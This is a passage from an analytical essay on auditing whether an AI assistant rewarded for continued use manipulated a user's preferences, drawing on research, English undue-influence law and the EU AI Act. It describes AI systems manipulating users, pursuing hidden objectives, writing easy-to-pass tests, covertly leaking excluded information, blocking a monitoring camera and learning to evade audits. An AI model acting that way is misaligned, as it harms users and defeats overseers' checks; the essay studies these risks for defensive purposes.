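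The definition must also include intent, because otherwise it would cover a system that does something covert, harmful and rewarding by accident while trying random actions during training. But covertness and harm concern the user, so an auditor who uses all four properties is again examining Maya.

### Logs and re-runs

AI influencers leave better evidence than human ones. A developer can store every message the assistant sent Maya, whereas nobody has a transcript of what her parents said about university. The developer can also restore the model to its state in March, which nobody can do with Maya, and collect a thousand replies to the same conversation with one detail changed.

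To test whether the developer's reward influenced the assistant, the auditor should change a detail that affects the reward but not Maya's decision. For example, the auditor might write two versions of Maya's message, one saying that the university provides its students with this assistant and the other saying that it provides a rival developer's assistant. If the assistant lists obstacles in 25% of its replies to one version and 60% of its replies to the other, the difference is very unlikely to come from the merits of the degree. Re-runs can also reveal considerations for and against university that the assistant can produce but left out of its replies to Maya.

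Carroll and Chan's paper discusses a related proposal by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which is to recognise agents by whether they would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A system that changes tactics to keep its influence over someone looks as if it is planning. A single altered message is weaker evidence, because training could produce a fixed habit of discouraging whatever sounds like leaving. If that habit is reliable, an audit may have enough reason for concern even without evidence of planning.

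To re-run the assistant faithfully, the auditor needs the exact version of the model, its hidden instructions, whatever it had stored about Maya, and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. Since the same input can produce different replies, the auditor should compare how often each kind occurs. She can't re-run the whole year, because as soon as the assistant sends a different message, somebody has to supply what Maya would have answered, and simulating Maya brings back all the problems of predicting her reflection.

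Logs also leave out much of what influenced Maya. They don't contain her talks with her sister, the articles she read, or the evening she opened the app, looked at it and closed it. Kanwal and Tran review research on how tools shape what people want by making some actions easy and others difficult. A transcript of Maya's messages may not record that the button for delegating a bill was large and the one for paying it herself was three screens away.

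Above all, the auditor can't tell from a log why a passage influenced Maya. "You've sounded tired whenever we talk about this" might mean nothing to most users but a great deal to someone whose mother used to say the same. The auditor can use re-runs to learn what made the assistant write that sentence, but not how the sentence affected Maya.

Access is a further obstacle. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that companies keep their recommender systems private partly to stop people gaming them, and that a company which lets researchers demonstrate manipulation can expect bad publicity. A developer has the same reason to share as little as possible.

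### What evaluations and model internals reveal about intent

Several recent evaluations measure manipulation directly. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI model. The model could behave manipulatively when instructed to, and it could change what participants believed and did. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was. An auditor who counts guilt trips and false urgency in Maya's transcripts therefore isn't measuring their effect. Tests that instruct a model to manipulate also show whether it can, not whether it tends to when its instructions are harmless.

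Measuring how much an influencer changes people's views doesn't show whether the influence was manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models are more persuasive than skilled humans, but an honest argument and a manipulative one can move someone's rating by the same number of points.

Researchers can also look for an objective inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it believed the models scoring its answers would reward, even when those models were wrong. They then asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

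This is encouraging evidence that access matters, but the teams knew to look for something suspicious, and the researchers had planted a single goal that could be stated in a sentence. Training Maya's assistant for continued use may instead have produced a loose collection of habits. Training data also helped the teams, so their success did not come only from reading the model's internal activity.

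Suppose an investigator finds a pattern of activity in the assistant that appears whenever a user seems likely to leave. The pattern could serve many purposes, such as helping the assistant say goodbye politely. To connect the pattern to the discouragement, the investigator would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the discouragement stops. Even if it did, she would have shown only that the assistant's estimate of whether Maya would leave affected its advice, not that the assistant planned to change Maya's mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that an AI system may use different concepts from people, so that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence anyone.

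A model's chain of thought can give more direct evidence, as when OpenAI's models wrote that they intended to cheat. Finding such a statement would be strong evidence against Maya's assistant, but not finding one would show little, particularly if Klenk is right that manipulation requires only a lack of care about reasons, not an intention to mislead.

### What a randomised comparison can establish

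To find out whether the assistant changed people's preferences, a developer could randomly give some users the assistant trained for continued use and others a version trained without that reward. Suppose that after a year, 60% of the exposed users and 40% of the unexposed users want to give up a plan like Maya's (call this wanting X). Exposure then raised the proportion by 20 percentage points on average.

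It doesn't follow that one in five of the exposed users who want X, or any other particular fraction, want it because of the exposure. Users could respond to exposure in four ways, and very different mixtures of these responses produce the same result. The table shows two such mixtures per 100 users.

| How the user would respond | Fewest users changed | Most users changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants X whether or not exposed | 40 | 0 |
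| Wants X only if exposed | 20 | 60 |
| Wants X only if not exposed | 0 | 40 |
| Never wants X | 40 | 0 |

In both mixtures, 60 users want X if everyone is exposed and 40 want it if nobody is. But exposure is necessary for 20 of those 60 users in one mixture and for all 60 in the other. So the probability that an exposed user who wants X would not have wanted it without exposure could be anywhere from one third to one.

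Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the general result in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). If *p*₁ is the proportion of exposed users who want X and *p*₀ the proportion of unexposed users who do, this probability of necessity, PN, satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right)\;\le\; PN\;\le\;\min\left(1,\frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

The bounds assume that assignment was random, that every user received the version assigned to her, and that one user's version didn't affect another user's preference. They also treat the percentages as exact, so they leave out sampling error, which matters more in a small trial. They apply to Maya only if she resembles the people in the trial and was exposed as if by chance. If she chose the assistant because she was already having doubts, the trial's figures alone don't bound her case. Tian and Pearl show how to combine experimental results with data on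 people who chose for themselves, which sometimes narrows the range.

If exposure never makes anyone less likely to want X, nobody belongs in the third row of the table and the probability is exactly one third. That assumption may be false, since some users will notice the constant obstacles and enrol out of stubbornness. At the other extreme, a probability of one requires the assistant to have reversed every user's preference, which is very hard to believe, although the two percentages are consistent with it.

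Without any such assumption, the auditor can conclude that exposure was more likely than not necessary only if *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀. That might be true in a narrower group. If, among users whose parents had urged them to study, 60% of the exposed and 10% of the unexposed wanted X, the probability that exposure was necessary would be at least five sixths.

Showing that the assistant was necessary would still not show that it manipulated Maya. Without the assistant, she might never have noticed her wish to please her parents, in which case the assistant was necessary in the benign version of her year too. Comparing the assistant with a version trained without the reward comes closer to isolating what the reward added, because that version can also help users think. But the comparison measures the effect of everything the reward changed, including any changes that made the assistant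 more useful.

### Training without the incentive

If individual cases are so hard to judge, a developer could instead try to build an assistant that gains nothing by changing its users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate interference. A person's preferences are an example. They cut the path by which changing Maya's preferences could raise the reward, without trying to specify which preferences she should have.

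An ordinary system chooses an action *a* to maximise its expected return *U*, which depends partly on the delicate state *Z* that the action brings about. A system with a path-specific objective imagines that the delicate state had developed as it would after some default action *ā*:

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_a)]\qquad\text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_{\bar a})]$$

During training, the developer would have a simulated Maya score the assistant's replies. Her plans would have evolved as they would with a default assistant. The assistant would still earn reward for explaining a bank charge well, but it would earn nothing extra for talking Maya out of university, because the simulated Maya would still plan to go.

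Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects a reward of 10. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. However, if a random error makes it push him in, it takes the short path. It won't use the person's position as a means, but it will take advantage of an accident. Maya's assistant could likewise avoid trying to end her study plan and still make the most of her free evenings once the plan had ended.

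They also tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Three versions of the method reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the system recommended articles at random. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and admit it is hard to prove. Political opinions may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides, but Maya's confidence with money probably isn't, because it weakens whenever someone else makes a decision for her.

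The scoring also depends on a counterfactual. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, no experiment can identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions. A developer has to simulate how Maya would have developed, or use a rough substitute such as freezing her preferences as they were in January. Even an inaccurate substitute removes the incentive, as long as the assistant cannot affect it.

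### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to discourage the side effects as well. They train a model on records of what users were shown and chose, and use it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed. Then they compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which they regard as unlikely to be very harmful. One comparison uses users' initial preferences, and another uses the preferences they would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The training objective rewards items that users would value under these two sets of preferences as well as under their current ones.

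Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. The table gives the average total scores of recommenders that had direct access to those users and were trained to maximise long-term reward.

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
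| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drove users towards one region of preferences, where they were more predictable, and they ended up choosing items they would not have valued before. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that a company might not consider slight. The training rewarded the improvement in the lower two rows, so that improvement shows that the method works as designed but is not independent evidence that the resulting preferences are better.

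In practice a developer couldn't observe true preferences and would have to rely on the predictive model. When Carroll and colleagues relied on it, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor who used such a model to decide whether a system was safe enough, rather than which of two was safer, could easily approve an unsafe one.

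The simulation also favoured the method in some respects. The researchers built it so that a long-term recommender would manipulate, and assumed they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to capture.

A penalty also needs a baseline, and random recommendations are an odd model of a natural life. For Maya, the alternative to this assistant might be a rival assistant, a search engine, a careers adviser or her parents. If the developer chooses her parents, the penalty protects their influence, which she was beginning to question in the benign version of her year.

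### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes another design, which limits how far back a reward can reinforce a system's actions. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, so Maya's continued use in December can reinforce a discouraging reply in March. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. Later events do not affect that reward. The overseer considers likely long-term effects when she judges a step, so the system can still learn long-term plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to her.

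The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, it summarised loan applications and then decided on them using its own summaries. Ordinary training taught it to covertly include information that it was supposed to leave out. The third was a grid world in which an agent could block the camera that monitored it. MONA prevented these multi-step strategies without the researchers having to detect them. None of the settings involved changing a person's preferences.

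MONA doesn't remove the incentive to influence someone within a single step. A flattering reply that earns immediate approval is still rewarded, as the ratings of sycophantic answers suggest. The method also fails if the overseer learns from usage figures which replies keep people subscribed and starts approving of those, because her approval then reflects the later reward. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good.

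Carroll and colleagues (2024), who supplied the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, explain why neither short nor long horizons are safe in general. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives a system more time to make up for what it first loses by influencing someone, as when Bob's later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. They prove that, in a simple class of models where a person's standards can change only once, a system that maximises her moment-by-moment satisfaction will always influence her over a long enough horizon if the change raises her average satisfaction. But a short horizon can hide the later harms of influence. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps serving clickbait because it counts the click but not the trust the reader loses next month.

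### Eight ways to score a changing person

The remaining question is which version of Maya the system should serve. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system influences a person if her standards develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The table lists the eight objectives they compared.

| Objective | How it evaluates the system's actions | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
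| Real-time reward | By the person's standards at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | By her standards at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | By her standards at the start | Can lock them in, and can still reward changing her |
| Natural-shift reward | By the standards she would have had if the system did nothing | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
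| Constrained real-time reward | By her current standards, but only if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By her current standards, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and weakens the system |
| Privileged reward | By one set of standards chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of standards she could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | May permit nothing except inaction |

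Carroll and colleagues class both path-specific objectives and penalties on preference shifts with natural-shift reward, so the faults in that row apply to both. A fixed or undisturbed standard can still reward influence, as in an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores everything by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Changing his standards earns no reward in itself, but it is a side effect of the outcome that his original standards favour.

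The last objective in the table is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. Among the policies that meet its condition, it selects one for which any alternative that does better by some standards does worse by others. Giving Maya accurate information about fees might qualify, but in Bob's case only inaction does, because the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the assistant becomes more persuasive, since it counts every set of standards that the assistant *could* produce. If the assistant could turn Maya into someone who despises all professional help, the objections of that hypothetical Maya would be enough to rule out its doing the bookkeeping.

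Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive best way to behave when preferences change, because every objective errs towards either unwanted influence or excessive caution. They are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without having solved this problem. But a friend usually gains little from which way Maya decides and hasn't practised on millions of other people, so the comparison is more reassuring about an assistant whose reward doesn't depend on her decision.

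## Rules that presume undue influence instead of detecting it

Courts dealt with advisers who gain from their own advice long before AI assistants existed. If a patient gives her house to her doctor, a court usually can't find out what they said in private. English courts therefore look at what they can observe, such as how much she depended on him, how unusual the gift was, and whether anyone else advised her. If those facts are suspicious enough, the doctor has to justify the gift or return it. A doctor who can't prove that his patient gave freely will lose the gift even if she did. The courts accept these errors so that fewer manipulators keep what they took.

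### Trust and a transaction that calls for explanation

The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, heard eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business. In seven, the lender wanted to enforce the security, and the wife argued that her husband had unduly influenced her. The eighth was a claim against a solicitor who had advised the wife.

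Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, described undue influence in terms philosophers would call historical. A court asks how the person came to intend the transaction, and won't let it stand if it would be unfair to treat her consent as an expression of her free will. He thought nobody could define the wrong more precisely, because people influence each other in too many ways.

Whoever alleges undue influence has to prove it, so a court doesn't start by presuming that anyone did wrong. But she can usually prove enough by establishing two facts:

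- She trusted the other party to manage her affairs, or he had gained some ascendancy over her.
- The transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives such as affection don't readily account for it.

The other party must then produce evidence that he didn't abuse his position. If he produces none, the court infers that he did. In an 1881 case, a father had persuaded his inexperienced children to mortgage their inheritance to pay his debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children won because the father never came to court to explain himself.

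In some relationships, including those of doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume that the doctor or solicitor had influence, and he can't rebut this. They don't presume that he misused it, so the patient or client must still point to something odd about the transaction. Without that requirement, as Lord Nicholls observed, courts would have to treat every birthday present from a child to a parent as suspect. A transaction needs a better explanation the more it disadvantages the vulnerable party.

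A bad bargain is only evidence of undue influence, though. The House of Lords had already decided that influence can be undue even if the transaction doesn't harm the person influenced.

### Reducing the risk without investigating it

The lenders in these cases hadn't influenced anyone, and they had no way of knowing what a husband had told his wife at home. Lord Nicholls didn't want them to investigate, because most wives would resent the questions, solicitors aren't equipped to ask them, and the answers would often be inconclusive. He therefore gave lenders a procedure that makes undue influence less likely without requiring them to determine whether it has occurred.

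A lender must act whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, however happy the marriage seems, and Lord Nicholls thought the same rule should apply whenever the relationship between guarantor and debtor isn't commercial. The lender must then contact the wife directly, ask her to choose a solicitor, and send the solicitor the relevant facts about her husband's finances. The solicitor meets her without her husband, explains that she could lose her home, and tells her that the decision is hers alone.

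Independent advice of this kind deals better with ignorance than with domination. Lord Bingham, another of the judges, expected the procedure to virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk of coercion to an acceptable level. A person can understand a transaction perfectly and still be acting under someone's influence, so the court still has to decide whether the advice freed her from it. The wife doesn't need the solicitor's approval and may sign against his advice, unless someone is obviously doing her a grievous wrong.

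Even ordinary banks had found an easy way to satisfy an earlier version of these rules. In 1993 the House of Lords suggested that a lender hold a private meeting with the wife. Banks generally didn't, partly because they feared later disputes about what a manager had said. Instead they asked for a letter from a solicitor confirming that he had advised her. Lawyers for the wives argued in 2001 that this advice was often a charade, and Lord Nicholls called its quality the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. His more detailed procedure was meant to make the advice more substantial, but he still allowed the solicitor to act for the husband as well, because a separate solicitor for the wife would cost too much.

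How much protection is justified depends partly on how common undue influence is. Lord Nicholls wrote that it affected "presumably a small minority" of wives. Auchmuty's *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, an alternative judgment written as an academic exercise, begins from the view that "it happens a lot". The real courts are still working out the rules, and the Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025 (Hill 2025, *Undue Influence*).

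### What the developer would have to explain

The first fact is unusually clear in Maya's case, since she has entrusted her finances to the assistant. The second is less clear. People often pay bookkeepers, so a modest subscription for help with bills doesn't call for explanation. It would be different if she had given the assistant control of all her savings or bought an expensive ten-year plan from its developer. Her decision about university isn't a transaction with the developer, so to cover it, a regulator would have to extend the rule from bargains to any major change of plan that benefits the adviser.

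If a regulator did so, the auditor would no longer need to prove what happened during the year. She would need to show that Maya relied on the assistant, that Maya dropped a long-standing plan, and that the developer earns more from users who drop such plans. The developer would then have to explain the change. In the benign version, it could produce the conversation in which Maya realised that she had been trying to please her parents, re-runs in which the assistant gave balanced answers, and evidence that she had discussed the decision with an independent adviser. But if Maya had come to that realisation alone, the developer might have nothing to produce, and her preference would fail although it was her own.

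A presumption of undue influence puts the burden of proof on the developer, the party best able to meet it. Having to prove that there was no manipulation gives the developer a reason to keep its records of conversations. If the auditor had to prove manipulation instead, the developer could protect itself by deleting half of them.

An influencer can game each part of the rule. It can take over one small decision at a time, so that no single step calls for explanation and the auditor would notice only by assessing the year as a whole. The developer can print a warning that nobody should rely on the assistant, then try to argue that Maya never trusted it, though a court that looks at how she behaved will give the warning little weight. Independent advice is the weakest part, because the assistant could recommend advisers who tend to approve of what it has done, or prepare Maya so thoroughly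 that any adviser would find her calm and well informed. A second AI system might also share the first one's faults if the same developer built both.

Maya's bank could also be required to tell customers, whenever they give an AI system authority over an account, what the system could do with the account and how to withdraw that authority. The bank would not have to judge a customer's state of mind. This requirement would do more to protect Maya's savings than her plans.

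### Presuming autonomy, and for whose benefit

Quante thinks we should instead normally presume that people are autonomous, and examine a particular case when someone has sufficient reason to doubt it. He says this practice ultimately rests on trust. He thinks we should give up looking for a complete list of conditions for autonomy, because we can never be sure we have thought of everything that might undermine it, and a demanding list would exclude ordinary people.

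This resembles the English rule in that a court also leaves a transaction alone until someone challenges it. But English judges have decided in advance that two observable facts are a sufficient challenge, which the person who benefited must then answer. Quante's structure is compatible with such a rule but doesn't include one. If "sufficient reason" meant direct evidence of manipulation, the default would most benefit capable influencers, because they leave the least evidence.

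The choice of default matters when the evidence is poor. Let *p* be the probability that Maya's preference is her own, given what the auditor has seen, and let *c*ₚ and *c*_f be the costs of a false pass and a false fail. Passing the preference has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{c_p}{c_p+c_f}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the auditor can pass a case when she is more than 50% confident. If a false pass is three times as bad as a false fail, she needs 75%, and the 60% she reached with the invented disclosure test would no longer justify a pass. But the default also affects how often people manipulate each other, because a developer that expects doubtful cases to be decided in its favor has more reason to create them.

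People can reasonably trust friends and shopkeepers, since most of them have neither the time nor the skill to remake someone's plans. Trust is less reasonable when a system's training rewards it for changing people's plans and its tendencies affect every user at once.

Christman's theory of political legitimacy offers a reason to keep presuming autonomy in spite of this. He distinguishes two kinds of authority a person can have when she speaks about herself. She might know best what moves her, which psychology gives us reason to doubt, or she might be entitled to speak for her values, whether or not she understands where they came from. Democratic debate requires only the second. He mainly argues that legitimacy doesn't depend on demanding standards of self-knowledge, and he adds in passing that if citizens fall short of such standards, we must treat them as if they met them. People who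 take a public position commit themselves to it and accept responsibility for it.

This seems right about Maya's vote, and probably about her bank account. But it doesn't follow that the developer may use her words as evidence that it treated her properly, because her entitlement to speak for herself protects her from other people, including the developer. So the auditor can presume that Maya is autonomous when the question is what she may do, and decline to presume it when the developer relies on her preference to keep its profits. Against a capable influencer, this looks better than presuming autonomy in every case or in none.

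### Autonomy as a position among other people

The English rule treats power and dependence as evidence of undue influence. Some philosophers go further and define autonomy partly in terms of power and dependence, so an auditor who observes either one is observing part of the criterion itself.

Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, defines an autonomous person as one whom others find hard to subject to their wills. Her autonomy depends on how easily someone could control her, whether or not anyone does. A slave whose master leaves him alone still lacks autonomy, because the master could change his mind. On this view, many familiar conditions of autonomy are forms of protection. These include legal rights, the habit of questioning what one learned as a child, and confidence in one's own competence. Garnett illustrates the last with the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband persuades his wife that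 she is losing her mind so that she won't discover his crimes.

An auditor could observe much of what matters under this theory. She could check whether Maya can move her records to another service, whether Maya can still access her own accounts, and whether anyone besides the assistant advises her. She wouldn't need to know whether the assistant had ever taken advantage of its position. But Maya might therefore rate poorly on autonomy in both versions of her year, if she gave the assistant the same powers in each.

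Garnett would not count this as an error, because his theory is about whole lives and, he says, isn't designed to judge particular choices. Someone can autonomously choose a life in which she will be less autonomous, as when a woman marries into a country whose laws give her husband power over her. The auditor therefore can't use the theory to determine whether Maya's decision about university was her own, but she can use it to assess how exposed Maya will be to the next attempt.

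Garnett's definition also might not cover an assistant that learned to discourage users without intending anything, because he requires that someone who changes another person's *preferences* intend the result. He doesn't require intent for changes to a person's *options*, so a wife who arranges her life around her husband's rages is subject to his will even if he never thinks about her. Resistance to other people's influence also isn't always healthy. Garnett accepts that some forms of arrogance make people more autonomous in his sense, though not in an attractive way. An assistant could exploit this by teaching Maya to dismiss her parents, her sister and the auditor, which would make her harder for everyone else to influence.

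Marina Oshana's relational account in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006) sets conditions on both a person's psychology and her relations to others. On her view, a contented slave doesn't govern himself, even if he has thought about his situation and approves of it, because other people have the final say over how he lives. Unlike Frankfurt's theory, hers can't be satisfied by making someone happier with her position, so an influencer would have to change the position itself. It could still fake that change, for example by giving Maya forty controls on a settings page she never opens.

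In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the right way, even if she endorses it. For example, a woman in a strongly patriarchal society may prefer to go hungry so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. If she endorses that preference, this may only show how deep the oppression goes. However, the preference must be shaped by the injustice itself. Someone whose kidnappers lock him in a room with a piano may come to love playing it, and that love can still be his own, because the injustice of his confinement played no part in forming it.

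This account would catch the patient influencer who makes a preference coherent and lasting. But the auditor would need to say what injustice the assistant did to Maya, and Enoch points out that it can't simply be the damage to her autonomy that the injustice is supposed to explain. It would be circular to say that the assistant wronged Maya by giving her a preference that isn't hers, and that the preference isn't hers because the assistant wronged her. The auditor needs a separate duty, such as a duty to disclose what the adviser earns from each decision. A regulator could write such duties down and check compliance with some of them against the developer's records. The developer would then have a reason to keep to the exact wording and look for whatever influence it still allows.

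Enoch also thinks people can make a tainted preference their own. To do so, Maya might have to understand how the preference arose and then knowingly endorse it. He thinks her motives for endorsing it must probably be free of the same defect, which the auditor would again have trouble establishing.

### The paternalism objection

All these approaches allow someone else to discount what Maya says she wants. Quante warns that an overly demanding conception of autonomy leads to intrusive paternalism and supplies a justification for it. The people most likely to fail such a standard are poor, dependent or controlled by someone else. An auditor who sets their views aside may be repeating, in a milder form, what the people around them already do.

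Enoch answers the charge of insult by arguing that when we say injustice shaped someone's preference, we criticise the injustice and imply nothing about whether she is a full agent or responsible for what she does. He also separates two values that are both called autonomy: non-alienation, which is living by commitments that are really one's own, and sovereignty, which is having the last word. Unlike Christman, he doesn't mean a feeling by non-alienation. The hungry woman's choice lacks non-alienation, but forcing her to eat could still violate her sovereignty. So a finding that Maya's preference isn't fully her own doesn't entitle anyone to send her to university.

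The English judges arrived at a similar division in practice. A wife who has received proper advice is free to make a foolish guarantee, and when a court does set one aside, the other party loses something. Maya would likewise stay free to skip university and use whatever bookkeeping service she liked. But she might lose this developer's willingness to offer the service, and the reply can't remove that loss. Lord Nicholls worried that if lenders couldn't rely on a wife's signature, they would stop lending against family homes, and couples who wanted the money would suffer. If developers had to justify every user's dependence on them, they might refuse to help people who have good reasons to depend on someone, such as those with failing eyesight.

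### Preferences stated before the influence begins

A less intrusive approach is to ask people early on how they would like their preferences to change. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argued in 2022 that recommender systems can't respect users' autonomy without considering their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Some users want a system to change their tastes, and a rule that treated every change as manipulation would fail them.

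In January, Maya might have written that she was open to changing her mind about university, but only after talking to someone with nothing to gain from the decision. If she wrote this before she first used the assistant, it would carry the same weight as her old letter to a friend, and a developer could collect such a statement from every user. The statement also helps in applying Garnett's account of subjection. Suppose a smoker hires a hypnotist to cure him, and she also implants a desire to buy her book. On Garnett's account, only the implanted desire subjects him to her will, because he endorsed her attempt to cure him but not her attempt to sell him the book. Maya's statement helps to show whether she endorsed the assistant's influence on her decision.

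But people can't foresee what they will learn. A statement that Maya never wanted to lose her ambition to study would count against her change of mind even in the benign version, where she discovered whose ambition it was. Statements about *how* she is willing to change are safer than statements about what she must keep wanting, but they are easier to interpret loosely. If she had written "help me think clearly about my future", the assistant could claim to have done that. Her parents may have shaped the statement too, so an early date doesn't prove that it is authentic.

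The form is the easiest thing to manipulate. A developer that designs it can offer a cheerful default such as "help me grow", which may sway even people who know about it, as defaults in advance directives can. An independent body could write the form instead. Maya should also be able to revise her statement, but if she can do so at any time, the assistant can talk her into a revision. She could be required to wait a month and talk to someone else first. A change that goes against her original statement would then be a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation, as an unusually large gift would be, but the new preference would not automatically be disregarded.

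### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act takes the other route and requires an authority to establish the wrong. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Applied to Maya, an authority would have to show that:

- the assistant used such a technique;
- the technique's objective or effect was to distort her behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
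- it caused her to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken;
- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

Almost every item on this list raises a difficulty that the auditor has already met. The third requires a judgement about what Maya would have done without the influence, which even a large randomised trial can leave unsettled. The fourth makes harm part of the wrong, whereas English judges treat it only as evidence. An assistant that made each of a million users slightly less independent might escape the ban for that reason. The ban also concerns decisions, so a changed preference matters only once someone acts on it. In 2022, Franklin, Ashton and two colleagues criticised the draft law and suggested that harm should include the loss of a person's time and of her right to an unmanipulated opinion.

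Because of the words "objective or effect", the authority doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including from human feedback, without its developer intending it. That describes Maya's assistant well. The guidelines also treat some persuasion as lawful, and a developer would certainly claim to be offering that kind.

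The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine violators since that August. No such fine seems to have become public, so nobody yet knows how much impairment a court would consider appreciable.

### How large a penalty has to be

Setting a transaction aside protects the victim but does little to deter the manipulator. If a court cancels one manipulated gift in twenty, he keeps the other nineteen and is no worse off for the one he returned. To deter him, the authority has to add a penalty, and how large it must be depends on how often he expects to pay it.

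Suppose that an authority audits 10% of cases and that an audit detects manipulation half the time. The chance that a manipulative developer pays for any one case is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If manipulation brings in an extra gain *G*, which the developer keeps even when caught, a penalty *P* deters only if

$$0.05\,P>G,\quad\text{so}\quad P>20\,G$$

If the developer also has to return the gain when caught, the additional penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. This assumes that the developer cares only about the average result.

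| Cases audited | Manipulation detected in an audit | Chance of paying | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 20 times the gain |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 100 times the gain |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 4 times the gain |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 2 times the gain |

The second row shows what happens if the influencer gets better at passing audits and nothing else changes. More auditing can make up for some of this, but the authority still depends on the test even if it audits everyone.

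False fails also raise the penalty needed to deter manipulation. If audits wrongly fail 10% of the honest cases they examine, an honest developer has a 1% chance of being penalized. Manipulation then adds only 4 percentage points to the risk, so the penalty has to exceed 25 times the gain. At that level, an honest developer expects to lose a quarter of *G* on every case. This is the strongest reason not to base very large penalties on weak tests.

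The authority can do better by penalising the developer's whole practice instead of each case. With 1,000 manipulated users, it would audit about 100. If its errors were independent, it would detect manipulation in about 50 of them, so it would almost certainly catch the developer, and a penalty slightly larger than the total gain would be enough. If its errors came from a single blind spot, so that the audit was equally likely to recognise this kind of manipulation in everyone or miss it in everyone, the penalty would have to be twice the total gain. Some shared blind spot is likely because one trained assistant talks to all the users.

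European law caps the fine for breaking the ban at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a large company has a 5% chance of paying the maximum fine, its expected fine is 0.35% of its turnover, which deters only a practice that earns less than that. A practice that keeps people subscribed could easily earn more.

A fine affects Maya's assistant only through what the developer does next, because the assistant owns no money and may have no information about the authority. The developer could change the reward so that it no longer depends on what Maya decides, which is what the authority wants. Or it could keep that reward and subtract points whenever an internal copy of the audit detects manipulation. The assistant would then learn to avoid the manipulation that the copy can detect, and the developer might sincerely believe that it had solved the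 problem. The authority should therefore keep some of its audit methods secret, and ask what the developer changed in the training as well as whether the assistant now passes.
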